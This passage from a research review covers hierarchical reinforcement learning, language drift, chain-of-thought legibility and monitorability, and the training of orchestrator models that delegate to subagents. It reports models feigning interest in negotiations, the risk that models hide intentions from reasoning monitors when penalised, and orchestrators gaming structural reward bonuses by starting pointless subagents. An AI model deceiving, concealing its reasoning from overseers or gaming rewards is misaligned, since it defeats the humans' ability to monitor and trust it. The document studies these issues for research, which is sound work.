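If finding a staircase has a reward of 2 and standing in an empty room has a reward of 0, the predicted chance that the model prefers the staircase is 88%.

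The temporary manager helps maintain the boundaries between skills. In the corridor, an *open-door* skill that always started training from cell 0 would also have to learn to fetch the key. With the manager, it starts only after *get-key* has finished. When the researchers trained each NetHack skill in separate episodes, most skills failed to learn to maximise their own rewards. The Merchant, for example, is of little use until other skills can reach a shop.

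After training, a user types a task, and the larger model writes a new manager for it as a short program that returns the number of the skill to run. The table shows how often several agents reached three places in the game. The last two columns are for agents that trained for several days of computing time on each task.

| Destination | MaestroMotif | Language model choosing every action | Trained on a language model's reward | Trained on the task's reward and game score |
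|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 0.1% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a longer task, the agent had to move between the first three levels until it had collected 20 gold pieces and defeated 25 monsters, and then try to quit the game. MaestroMotif succeeded in 24.8% of attempts, and the other methods that take instructions in words never did. A language model could judge progress and order the skills but could not play the game key by key, so its prior knowledge was useful mainly at the level of subtasks.

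The comparison favoured MaestroMotif in one respect, because its skills closely matched the tests. Three of the tests counted purchases and sales, prices identified, and items checked for curses, which are tasks the Merchant and Worshipper skills are meant to perform. The researchers acknowledge that a program can only produce behaviour that the available skills can express.

The design is stronger evidence that the subgoals are readable than the measurements are. A person can read the manager's program and see which condition starts which skill. But whether a skill's behaviour matches its name depends on how the language model judged the recorded games, and the researchers measured success at tasks, not how well each skill matched its description. They also chose the five skills themselves, so the results do not test whether a language model's own list of subtasks would match a person's.

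In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues divide methods that use pretrained models into four families. The first rewards an agent when the vector representing its situation is similar to the vector representing a description. The second uses feedback from a model, as MaestroMotif does, the third has a model write rewards as code, and the fourth uses the model as the policy. In the NetHack test, agents trained with the first kind of method reached the Gnomish Mines in only 3% of attempts.

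The more recent NetHack agents of Henaff and colleagues and of Matthews and colleagues also use rewards that people named, but their managers learn by reinforcement learning. These managers can discover combinations that no one would have programmed, but they have no readable program.

### Language drift

In MaestroMotif, the language models do not learn from the game, so their words keep their ordinary meaning. When language models are trained on reward, their words can lose that meaning, which researchers call language drift. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) reported an early case. They collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls that each valued differently. They trained a model to imitate these conversations, then had it negotiate with a copy of itself, with its share of the items as the reward. When they updated both copies,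 the messages diverged from human language.

As a remedy, the researchers froze one copy and gave the other a round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The trained copy's language still changed a little. Its perplexity on human conversations, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86, although the researchers note that this may reflect a different negotiating strategy rather than worse English. Against the frozen copy, the trained negotiator averaged 7.1 points out of 10 to its opponent's 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.3, slightly below the 4.7 averaged by the model trained only by imitation, because fewer conversations ended in agreement. Some of what it had learned therefore worked better against its training partner than against people.

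*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a translation game that makes it possible to measure drift at every step. One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had learned to translate beforehand. The first was then trained to raise the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, so nothing rewarded good English. The researchers tried two additions to the reward, the message's probability under an English language model and how well the message matched a picture of the scene.

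They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, with no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with the picture reward | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both learn, with the language-model reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
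| Both learn, with both rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Without a constraint, the English score fell by more than half while the German score improved. The messages dropped common words such as "to" and repeated others, as in "table table table". One network used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences that called for "child", although nothing in its earlier training linked the two words. The second network still produced the right German word in the reported examples. The networks had started out with ordinary English but developed a private code of the kind that relabelling allows.

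The constraints also improved the German translations. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints kept the first network's language more stable, which made it easier for the second network to learn. Constraints of this sort therefore need not reduce performance, and the 0.1 advantage assumed for the opaque decomposition in the earlier example may be wrong for a particular task.

The language-model reward improved fluency more than meaning. Messages trained with it alone were slightly more fluent than those trained with both rewards, but further from the correct English. The researchers give the example of "democracy is a political system" as a message about two elephants and a lion. A language model that sees only the message cannot penalize this mismatch. The penalty in the formula above is stricter if the prior is the original translator, which gives that sentence a very low probability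 for a French text about elephants. A manager's prior likewise has to depend on the task and the current state, since "open the door" is good English even in a room without a door.

A later remedy, seeded iterated learning, improved both the German and English scores in the same game, whereas a standard training method gained 11.3 points in German and lost 10.2 in English (*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, 2020). In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman instead had a language model propose several messages and learned to rank them by how well they served the task. In a game about identifying pictures, agents trained this way communicated with people better than the alternatives they tested. Ranking limits drift because the agent can only send what the model proposes. A coded message with a probability of 1 in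 1,000 appears among 20 proposals about 2% of the time.

### Reasoning text after reinforcement learning

Recent language models provide a much larger test of whether the prior survives. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct answers. The reasoning then affects the reward only through what comes after it, like the English in the translation game.

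*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compares 14 models. Three of them (R1, R1-Zero and QwQ) often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose in the final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were more legible. Harder questions produced less legible text. Accuracy fell heavily when a model received only the legible parts of its own reasoning, which suggests that the illegible parts helped, although the cuts themselves may also have confused the models. But among many answers to the same question, legibility had no real correlation with success. The illegible text was common without any clear advantage in reward, so a stronger penalty in the formula might have removed it with little loss.

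*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) found the opposite for R1. R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B all scored above 99% for legibility on tasks the researchers considered difficult, and no sample scored below 50%. A language model rated the samples, and a second model from the same family gave similar results. Since the two studies disagree about the same model, legibility scores probably depend a good deal on the questions and the rater, and a single score is weak evidence about any model.

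Experiments that push on the prior directly are more informative about causes, though they use small models. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from autumn 2025, researchers gave models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters further training on mathematics problems:

- They made the models choose words more randomly during training. At the highest setting, the smaller model's accuracy held up or improved while nonsense accumulated in its text, but the steps needed for the answer usually stayed readable between the nonsense. At lower settings there was little or none.
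- They reversed the sign of the penalty, so that departing from the original model earned reward. The models often still solved the problem in plain words and then added long strings of repeated symbols.
- They rewarded answers close to a fixed length, hoping to make the models compress their reasoning into a code. With a strict limit of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), the larger model learned to hit the length and mostly stopped doing useful calculation. A more tolerant version produced answers of about 180 tokens, with accuracy down to 47% from a peak of 80%.

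In the second result, the models drifted in an easy way, by adding symbols after the solution. This changed the text a great deal without disturbing the reasoning, so the models had no need to invent a code. The researchers found no case of reasoning that was both compressed into an unreadable form and still useful. They describe some of these pressures as unrealistic, and the failure of small models to learn a code is weak evidence about what larger ones could learn.

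### Legible text and faithful text

Readable reasoning can still give a false account of how a model reached its answer. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) distinguish readability from faithfulness, which requires that the reasoning reflect the computation the model performed. Monitoring a model through its reasoning requires both, but they matter only if the model needs written reasoning for difficult tasks. Language drift makes reasoning unreadable, while a justification that the model composes after settling on an answer can be unfaithful even if it is in perfect English.

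The earlier experiments contain examples of each. The "punk" message was illegible, or at least misleading, to an English reader, but the second network often acted on it correctly. By contrast, Lewis and colleagues' negotiators used language that any person could read, but sometimes feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could concede it later.

The same distinction matters for the largest models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in the system card "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as Davies and Bearman quote it. It also reported that Astra can complete far more tasks without any written reasoning. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour and intentions from its reasoning, so neither statement means that Astra's text is gibberish. Press reports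 attributed the change to a design that lets the model do more computation before it writes each word, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible.

A penalty that keeps words close to the prior scores only the text that the model writes. If a manager can plan several subtasks ahead without writing the plan down, its subgoals can be ordinary English and still leave out the reason for them, and the penalty will not detect the omission.

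Rewarding text directly for looking good can make matters worse. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a model's reasoning gives it an incentive to hide an intention without changing its behaviour. Rewarding a manager for subgoals that a judge finds clear would carry a similar risk, since a clear sentence would earn the reward whatever the worker did next. Jiang and colleagues' worker did not have this problem, because its reward depended on whether the sentence had become true of the scene. This approach requires a reliable way to check the sentence. Checking is easy for "red ball in front of blue cube" and much harder for "find out why the program crashes".

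## Training language models to delegate

A language model that has to find out why a program crashes can pass parts of the job to other language model instances. Researchers call the first model the orchestrator and the others subagents. The orchestrator acts as the manager and the subagents as workers, except that several subagents can work at once and the orchestrator writes each subtask itself instead of picking from a fixed list.

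The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the main public example of an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning. Zhang (2026) collected 84 works up to May 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and called Moonshot's orchestrator the clearest public case. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell products in which models delegate to other models, but neither company has disclosed whether it trains those models to delegate.

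### One delegation step

In K2.5's Agent Swarm mode, delegation goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator creates a subagent by writing a name and a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets out the subagent's role, abilities and limits.
2. It writes a subtask and assigns it to that subagent. It can assign several subtasks at the same time.
3. Each subagent works on its subtask by searching the web, opening pages and so on. It has its own context, the text that a model works from, and does not share the orchestrator's.
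4. The subagent returns a single message. The orchestrator does not receive a record of the steps behind it.
5. The orchestrator delegates again, uses a tool itself or writes the final answer. The reward arrives only after the answer.

The tool that creates subagents has no separate setting for context or tools, so the orchestrator controls both mainly through the subtask description it writes. For example, if the orchestrator has learned that a program crashes only on large files but leaves this out of the description, the subagent has to find it out again.

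A subtask is close to an option in the formal sense because it starts, runs for many steps and ends on its own. According to the announcement on the Kimi website, K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls on one task.

### Frozen subagents

Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats their messages as observations, like the results of a web search. The researchers give two reasons for not training the subagents too. Whether the final answer is correct does not show which subagents deserve credit, and training both levels together is unstable.

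This is the old difficulty of training a manager and a worker at once, and the simplest way around it is to freeze the worker. What the orchestrator learns about a frozen subagent's abilities stays true. The subagents do change during K2.5's training, because Moonshot starts with small ones to save computation and then moves to larger ones, but they don't learn from the orchestrator's tasks. The report describes no stage in which the two levels learn together. A frozen subagent also can't learn a private code, so the orchestrator has a reason to keep writing subtasks that an ordinary language model understands.

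The learning rule compares several attempts at the same task. If the orchestrator makes K attempts at task *x*, the update for attempt *j* is proportional to

$$r(x,y_j)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x,y_k)$$

where r(x,y_j) is the reward for that attempt. Suppose two of four attempts succeed and earn 1 each, and the other two earn 0. The average is 0.5, so training pushes up the probability of everything the orchestrator wrote in the successful attempts by 0.5, and pushes down everything it wrote in the failed ones by the same amount. If a successful attempt contained nine good subtasks and one useless one, training reinforces all ten.

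Zhang argues that this gets worse as runs get longer, because one reward at the end covers more decisions. In a run of 1,500 steps, a single message pointing out that the plan won't work can turn failure into success, yet it gets the same credit as routine messages. Zhang deliberately gives no rate at which the signal weakens.

The rule also penalizes moving away from the orchestrator's previous version. This limits how far the model moves in one update but not how far it can drift over many, whereas Korbak and colleagues' penalty measures the distance from the original pretrained model.

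### Serial collapse and spurious parallelism

When K2.5's orchestrator is rewarded only for the final result, it tends to do everything itself. Moonshot calls this serial collapse and describes it as a local optimum, meaning that every small change lowers the reward although a large one would raise it. An orchestrator that has never delegated will probably do it badly at first, so its early attempts lower its reward and it learns to stop before it gets good at delegating. When options collapse into one, the cause is similar, since the option that starts out ahead gets all the practice.

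Moonshot therefore adds two bonuses to the reward:

$$r = r_{perf}+\lambda_1\, r_{parallel}+\lambda_2\, r_{finish}$$

The first term, r_perf, scores the result. The second, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. The orchestrator can exploit this term by starting many subagents without dividing the task usefully, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The third term, r_finish, is meant to discourage this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the second and third terms, to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the result is rewarded.

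To illustrate what each part does, suppose both weights start at 0.1, r_parallel is the number of subagents divided by ten, and r_finish is the share of subtasks completed. Suppose also that the orchestrator succeeds 60% of the time when it works alone. When it divides the task into five real subtasks and four get finished, it succeeds 50% of the time early in training and 70% late in training. If it creates pointless subtasks, its success rate stays at 60%.

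| Behaviour | Reward early, with bonuses | Reward late, without bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Five real subtasks, four finished | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Ten pointless subtasks, none finished | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Ten pointless but easy subtasks, all finished | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Without the bonuses, real delegation would earn 0.50 early in training, less than working alone, and the orchestrator would stop delegating. The bonuses raise this to 0.63. But they also make it rewarding to create pointless subtasks, and r_finish adds to the orchestrator's reward if those subtasks are easy to complete. Late in training, with the bonuses still in place, real delegation would earn 0.83 and pointless but easy subtasks would earn 0.80. Removing the bonuses widens this gap from 0.03 to 0.10.

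It is hard to say how closely this matches the real training, because Moonshot has not published the weights on the two bonuses, the schedule for reducing those weights, or an exact formula for either bonus. Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for speedup over working alone, but *Kimi K2.5* labels it an instantiation reward, which is given for starting subagents whether or not they save time. The difference matters a lot for spurious parallelism, because idle subagents would earn nothing under a speedup reward.

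The orchestrator can fall back into serial collapse if the bonuses end before it has learned to delegate well, and it learns to exploit them if they last too long. Zhang points out that nobody has a theory of the right schedule and suggests tying it to some measurable sign of progress instead of a count of training steps.

### Critical steps

Moonshot also changed how it counts steps. If an orchestrator has a limit on its total number of steps, starting subagents saves nothing, because every step a subagent takes uses up the same allowance. K2.5's limit instead applies to critical steps:

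$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{main}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{sub,i}\Big)$$

The run has T stages. In each stage, the orchestrator takes S_main steps, usually one, and may start a group of subagents. The stage then lasts as long as the slowest subagent in the group. The name comes from the critical path in project planning, the chain of jobs that determines how soon a project can finish.

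Suppose a task needs 20 steps of research and one step to write the answer. Starting a group of subagents takes the orchestrator one step.

| How the orchestrator does the research | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Does it all alone | 21 | 21 |
| Three subagents one after another, taking 4, 6 and 10 steps | 24 | 24 |
| The same three subagents at once | 22 | 12 |
| Three subagents at once, taking 7, 7 and 6 steps | 22 | 9 |
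| The same, plus two idle subagents taking 1 step each | 24 | 9 |
| Twenty subagents at once, taking 1 step each | 22 | 3 |

With a limit of 15 critical steps, the first two plans fail and the other four succeed. The measure rewards running subagents at the same time and dividing the work evenly. The two idle subagents neither help nor hurt a plan under this measure, so it removes one incentive for spurious parallelism without penalising it.

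Critical steps also don't measure whether the orchestrator divides the task where a person would. If the 20 steps were lookups of 20 companies, the orchestrator could group them by industry, alphabetically or at random and get the same number of critical steps.

Moonshot also chose training tasks that are hard for one agent to finish within the limits, such as searching many independent sources, reading long documents and downloading large numbers of files. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel. The designer's limits make it worthwhile to divide the task, as with the corridor worker that saw only its own cell, and the training tasks partly determine which divisions the orchestrator learns.

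### What the swarm achieved

Moonshot tested the swarm on three benchmarks. BrowseComp questions take a lot of browsing to answer. WideSearch tasks require collecting many facts, and the score combines the share of collected items that are correct with the share of all correct items that the system found. The third benchmark is an in-house set whose tasks include reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of more than 100,000 words.

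| Benchmark | One agent | One agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

The BrowseComp row is the most informative. The swarm beat the single agent in the first column by 17.8 points, but that agent failed automatically whenever its text exceeded 256,000 tokens. In the second column, the agent discarded its history and carried on whenever its text passed a threshold, which recovered 14.3 of the 17.8 points. Most of the swarm's advantage on this benchmark may therefore come from keeping each model's text short, which subagents do because each has its own context. The remaining 3.5 points could be due to better division of the work, but each BrowseComp figure comes from a single run.

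The WideSearch scores average four runs. The swarm gained 16.7 points on the in-house benchmark, but Moonshot designed its tasks to reward parallel work.

On WideSearch, the time a single agent needed grew from 1.8 to more than 7 units as the target score rose from 30% to 70%, while the swarm's time stayed between 0.6 and 1.6. The swarm was 3 to 4.5 times as fast, with the largest advantage at the highest target. The Kimi announcement gives the same range for the reduction in critical steps. Neither elapsed time nor critical steps includes all the subagents' work, so a swarm can finish sooner and still use more computation in total. On BrowseComp, for example, the orchestrator was limited to 15 steps, but each subagent could take up to 100.

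Moonshot reported all these figures itself, and few of them isolate the effect of training. It did not report benchmark scores with either bonus removed, with an ordinary step limit, or with subagents that learn. It also did not compare the trained orchestrator on these benchmarks with the same model given the delegation tools but not the training. A training curve shows accuracy and the number of parallel subagents rising together, which fits the claim that delegation helped, though both could rise for other reasons.

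According to Zhang, a later model, K2.6, raised the reported limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot did not link these limits to a new training objective, so Zhang treats them as evidence of how the product runs. An orchestrator trained with 100 subagents may not manage 300 as well, and Zhang says this kind of generalisation is understudied.

### Other structural rewards

Moonshot's bonuses are structural rewards, which pay for the form of the orchestrator's plan and not only for the answer. Other groups weight them very differently. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, trained an orchestrator called ParaManager with only 4 billion parameters. In each of up to 12 rounds, it can make four calls at once. Each call goes to a tool, such as one that runs Python code, or to one of three larger models in a particular role, such as solving a subproblem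 or reviewing the reasoning so far. Its reward is a plain sum:

$$R=R_{task}+R_{fmt}+R_{div}+R_{eff}$$

Each part lies between 0 and 1:

- R_task is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- R_fmt is the share of rounds in which the orchestrator's output follows the required format.
- R_div pays 0.5 if the orchestrator makes at least 1.25 calls per round on average, and another 0.5 if it uses at least three different tools.
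- R_eff pays in full for runs of up to 12,288 tokens that cost up to 8 units of tool use, and falls to zero when both reach twice that amount.

Four rounds with two calls in the first and one in each of the others average exactly 1.25 calls per round, so a single extra call is enough to earn the first half of R_div. Summing the rewards also lets structure make up for a wrong answer. A short, correctly formatted run that finds the right answer with one tool and one call per round earns 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. An equally short and well-formatted run that makes the extra call, uses three tools and gets the wrong answer earns 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The learning rule compares attempts at the same task, so it would treat these two as equally good.

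ParaManager averaged 70.48% over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. A version that could make only one call at a time averaged 66.48%, and the best single model, using a majority vote over eight answers, averaged 66.88%. On the mathematics problems, the parallel version used 18% more tokens than the serial one but finished in 20% less time. When the researchers replaced the three models with larger ones that ParaManager had never used, it still did better on average than the other systems they tested.

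Yuan and colleagues attribute part of the gain to cross-checking, in which the orchestrator makes several calls on the same problem and compares the results. This is a sensible use of parallel calls, but it doesn't divide the task, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how well an orchestrator decomposes a problem.

The distribution of calls is equally hard to interpret. Before training, the orchestrator sent most calls to one model. Afterwards, it split them 34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6% among three models, and its use of tools was also more varied. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as matching models to subtasks according to their strengths. But choosing models at random would produce the same even split, and training directly rewards the use of several tools. Testing their interpretation would require checking whether particular subtasks go to particular models. Limiting the orchestrator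 to one model reduced its average to 65.54%, so using several models helped, though choosing among them at random might have helped too.

ParaManager also gives an independent example of serial collapse. When reinforcement learning began without prior supervised training on examples of successful runs, the orchestrator stopped calling tools and answered directly in one turn, despite a bonus for parallel calls. Early on, the model rarely wrote calls that the system could execute, so delegating mostly produced errors. A bonus for delegating can help only if the orchestrator already delegates successfully some of the time.

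In Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, the reward protects the answer much more strictly. Their orchestrator, a model with 7 billion parameters, either answers directly or writes a plan that assigns each subtask to one of nine commercial models, whose prices differ by a factor of more than 100. The workers stay frozen. The reward for a whole run is

$$R=b\,\big[(1-\alpha)+\alpha(1-\hat c)\big]+(1-b)\,S,\qquad 0\le S\le 0.10$$

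Here *b* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, ĉ is the cost of the run on a scale from 0 to 1, and S rewards a plan in the right format. The researchers set α to 0.1, so a correct answer earns between 0.90 and 1.00 depending on its cost, while a wrong one earns at most 0.10 however well formatted its plan is. This cap prevents the orchestrator from gaining much reward through low-cost wrong answers. Individual turns can also earn small rewards, for instance for repairing an earlier failure.

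During training, Cui and colleagues hid the workers' names behind labels and reshuffled the labels for every task, much as Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours in Hanabi. The shuffling prevents the orchestrator from learning that a particular brand is good, so it has to judge the workers by what they return.

Uno-Orchestra averaged 77.0% over 13 benchmarks, about 16% above the best competing system that divides tasks into a workflow, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question. On simple questions, it usually made a single call to a cheap model. In K2.5's training this would look like serial collapse, but Cui and colleagues count it as a success, because dividing a simple question only adds cost. An orchestrator that works alone has collapsed only if delegating would have helped with that task.

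| System | Structural reward | What a wrong answer can earn | Penalty for moving away from |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | Starting subagents, finishing subtasks | Both bonuses at first, neither at the end | Its own previous version |
| ParaManager | Format, parallel calls, varied tools, economy | Up to 3 out of 4 | Nothing |
| Uno-Orchestra | Valid plans, plus small amounts per turn | About 0.1 out of 1 | A frozen reference model |

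The settings in the last column affect how the orchestrator writes. Only Uno-Orchestra penalizes the orchestrator for drifting from a fixed reference, as in Korbak and colleagues' formula, although the weight on its penalty is just 0.001. Yuan and colleagues left the penalty out to let the orchestrator explore more freely, but they ran only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, which gives its language little time to drift.

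### The value of delegating when nobody tried the alternative

To know whether an orchestrator was right to delegate, one has to know what would have happened if it had worked alone. Let G stand for everything that has happened in a run so far. The value of delegating at that point is

$$\Delta(G)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid G,\text{delegate}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid G,\text{work alone}]$$

Zhang argues informally, without a proof, that researchers cannot determine this difference from ordinary training runs unless the runs include both choices from the same G or the researchers make strong extra assumptions. If the orchestrator always delegates at G, the runs contain no information about the second term, so any value for it fits the data equally well.

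Comparing delegated runs with other runs does not show whether delegating helped. Suppose an orchestrator delegates every hard task and succeeds half the time, and does every easy task alone and succeeds 90% of the time. Delegating appears to lower the success rate by 40 percentage points. But if the orchestrator would have solved only 20% of the hard tasks alone, delegating raised its success rate on them by 30 points, and if it would have solved 70% alone, delegating lowered it by 20 points. The records would be the same in both cases, because the orchestrator never tried a hard task alone.

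Some randomness in whether the orchestrator delegates makes it easier to measure the benefit of delegation. If the orchestrator works alone in 5% of 1,000 runs from the same G, those 50 runs are enough to estimate a success rate near 50% to within about 14 percentage points. That would reveal a large benefit from delegation, but not one of 5 points. The runs also have to start from the same G. The first decision is easy to compare because all attempts at a task begin the same way. After that, each attempt contains different text, and two runs almost never reach the same point again.

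This also explains why serial collapse is hard to escape. The learning rules of these systems compare a group of attempts at the same task, and ParaManager and Uno-Orchestra both use groups of eight. If an orchestrator delegates in 5% of its attempts, the chance that a group contains no delegation is 0.95⁸, or 66%. At 1%, it is 92%. As delegation becomes rarer, fewer groups contain both choices to compare, so an orchestrator that has mostly stopped delegating gets little evidence that it should start again. Likewise, one that always delegates gets little evidence that it should stop. A bonus such as r_parallel keeps both choices in use for a while, but doesn't measure which one was better.

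Uno-Orchestra assigns credit to each turn by comparing it with turns of the same position and action type in other attempts at the same question. This gives the orchestrator more information about which plans work. But if direct answers and plans count as different types of action, the method compares plans only with other plans, and the orchestrator must still learn whether to delegate at all from the outcomes of whole runs.

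The most direct solution would be to save the state of a run, continue it once with delegation and once without, and repeat this often enough to compare the average outcomes. That takes a lot of compute when one run can involve hundreds of tool calls. The alternative is to train a model to predict the outcome of the choice the orchestrator did not make, but the training would require examples of that choice. Zhang found no estimate of the value of not delegating in the works he collected. Those works use bonuses, estimates of task complexity, or a search over possible plans instead.

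He also found none that explicitly trains the decision to stop. ParaManager chooses when to finish, and its reward for the whole run affects that choice along with all the others, but no part of the reward is specific to stopping. Option-critic, by contrast, had a separate learning rule for termination, though the rule pushed in the wrong direction.

This means that frequent delegation in an orchestrator's plan is not evidence that delegation helps. An orchestrator may write that it is splitting up a task because the parts are independent, but the split may still make no difference to the result. Checking whether it did would require the same kind of intervention as a test of faithfulness.

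### What these studies measure

*Kimi K2.5* reports accuracy, elapsed time and critical steps. Yuan and colleagues report accuracy, tokens, delay and how often the orchestrator used each tool, and Cui and colleagues report accuracy, cost and the amount of text per question. None of these metrics measures whether a subtask corresponds to a step a person would name, or whether a subagent did what the subtask required.

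K2.5's finish rate comes closest to addressing the second question, but Moonshot doesn't explain how it decides that a subtask is complete. *Uno-Orchestra* describes its supervised examples as correctly decomposed, but selects them only by checking the final answer. A poor decomposition that happens to produce the right answer would also pass.

The gap extends beyond these three systems. Zhang proposes that benchmarks for teams of models measure four things: task success, efficiency of parallel work, quality of collaboration, and overhead, such as the resources each delegation uses. Most of the benchmarks he reviewed measure only task success. Even his measure of collaboration covers things like repeated messages and whether agents agree, so a team could score well on all four with subtasks that no person would have chosen.

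Moonshot offers illustrations instead. One figure is a word cloud of the subagents that K2.5 created during its tests. Another shows a task in which K2.5 had to build a web page about 24 hours of video-game footage stored in 32 files. The orchestrator started one subagent for each file and asked it for a timeline of events and the moments when the player's level went up. The orchestrator then started nine more subagents to cut short clips.

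These subtasks are easy to understand, and a person might well divide the job the same way. But the orchestrator mentioned in its reasoning a file with instructions to use parallel subagents for large videos, so the example is weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught it this division. The orchestrator also planned in its reasoning for the first clip to show 30 seconds of the opening battle, but it asked the subagent for only ten and gave the exact command to run. The subagent cut a ten-second clip and reported success.

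## What the record of options predicts for delegated subtasks

The exchange between K2.5 and its video subagent has the same parts as an option. The orchestrator wrote an instruction, and the subagent worked through several steps on its own, then returned control with a reply. Research on options can therefore suggest how reinforcement learning will change such instructions, as long as the differences between the two settings are clear.

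### Matching the parts

| Hierarchical reinforcement learning | Delegation between language models |
|---|---|
| Manager | Orchestrator |
| Worker | Subagent |
| Option | One subagent call, from instruction to reply |
| Subgoal | The written instruction |
| Termination | The subagent returns a result or runs out of budget |
| Intrinsic reward | Usually none, sometimes a judge's score for the subtask |

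A subagent call is a semi-Markov option, because the subagent's next step depends on everything in its context. As with any option, running it to its end can delay the correction of mistakes. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the chance of timely help in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*. Suppose a subagent needs at least H steps to work coherently, something goes wrong at a random moment, and the orchestrator can step in only when the subagent finishes. The chance that help arrives within δ steps is then at most δ/H, which is 25% for a 20-step subtask and a five-step window.

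Delegated subtasks also differ from options in four ways. Option-critic's workers start with random policies, so an option that the manager rarely selects stays useless, whereas a subagent is a pretrained model that can search the web or write code on its first call. An instruction to a subagent is a sentence, so it has a meaning before training starts. Designers often freeze the subagents, which satisfies the SMDP theorem's assumption that options are fixed. Finally, a subagent that did not train with the orchestrator cannot follow a private code.

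Together with the record of options, these differences suggest four predictions:

- Without a reward for delegating, an orchestrator delegates less and less.
- If that reward stays in place throughout training, the orchestrator learns to collect it without usefully dividing the work.
- If the subagents are frozen, instructions stay understandable, because only ordinary language works.
- If both levels train together, the meaning of the instructions can drift.

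### Whether delegation shrinks

K2.5's serial collapse fits the prediction that delegation shrinks. But options in an MDP shrink because single actions can always do the whole job, and some orchestrators can't do the whole job without delegating.

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained the Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes plans for seven workers instead of answering questions itself. Each plan has up to five steps, and each step specifies a subtask, a worker, and whether that worker sees the earlier steps. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for a plan the system cannot read. This reward does not favour longer plans, yet the Conductor's plans averaged three steps. It mostly used one or two steps for multiple-choice questions and three or four for programming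 problems.

The lead agent in *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), trained to collect facts into tables, is similar because its only tool calls subagents. These systems suggest the narrower prediction that an orchestrator will delegate less when it can do the work itself.

Nielsen and colleagues report that the Conductor sometimes delegated its own role to a stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then invented the subtasks and directed the other models. In such a run, the Conductor's own subtasks show very little about how the system divided the problem.

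### Whether a permanent bonus gets faked

Agents often find an easier way to earn a structural bonus than the designer intended. For example, DIAYN's simulated ant earned its reward for distinguishable skills by holding different postures. ParaManager kept its structural bonuses throughout training, but its results do not show whether the bonuses taught it to divide the work usefully. A direct test would be to train the same orchestrator twice, once with a permanent bonus and once with one that fades, and compare how many subtasks affect the answer. None of these projects included that comparison.

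An orchestrator can also pad its plans without any bonus. Xu and colleagues describe a common failure in which the lead agent keeps starting subagents without improving the answer. They trained one model to play every role and gave all the agents in a run the same credit, based on the final result. A run with many subagents could then dominate the update, so they average over agents:

$$\text{update}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\left[\frac{\ell_{k,1}(A_k)+\dots+\ell_{k,n_k}(A_k)}{n_k}\right]$$

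K is the number of attempts at a question, nₖ is the number of agents in attempt *k*, Aₖ is that attempt's credit, and each ℓ is the training signal from one agent, averaged over the words it wrote. If two successful attempts earn equal credit, dividing by nₖ keeps one with ten agents from counting five times as much as one with two. Extra agents therefore help only if they improve the answer.

As a side effect of the correction, the model learns less about dividing a task from the attempts that divide it most, because the lead agent's own text carries half the weight of the smaller attempt but only a tenth of the weight of the larger one.

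### Whether frozen subagents keep instructions readable

The Conductor's workers, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were frozen. It is a good test of the prediction about frozen subagents because Nielsen and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model to zero.

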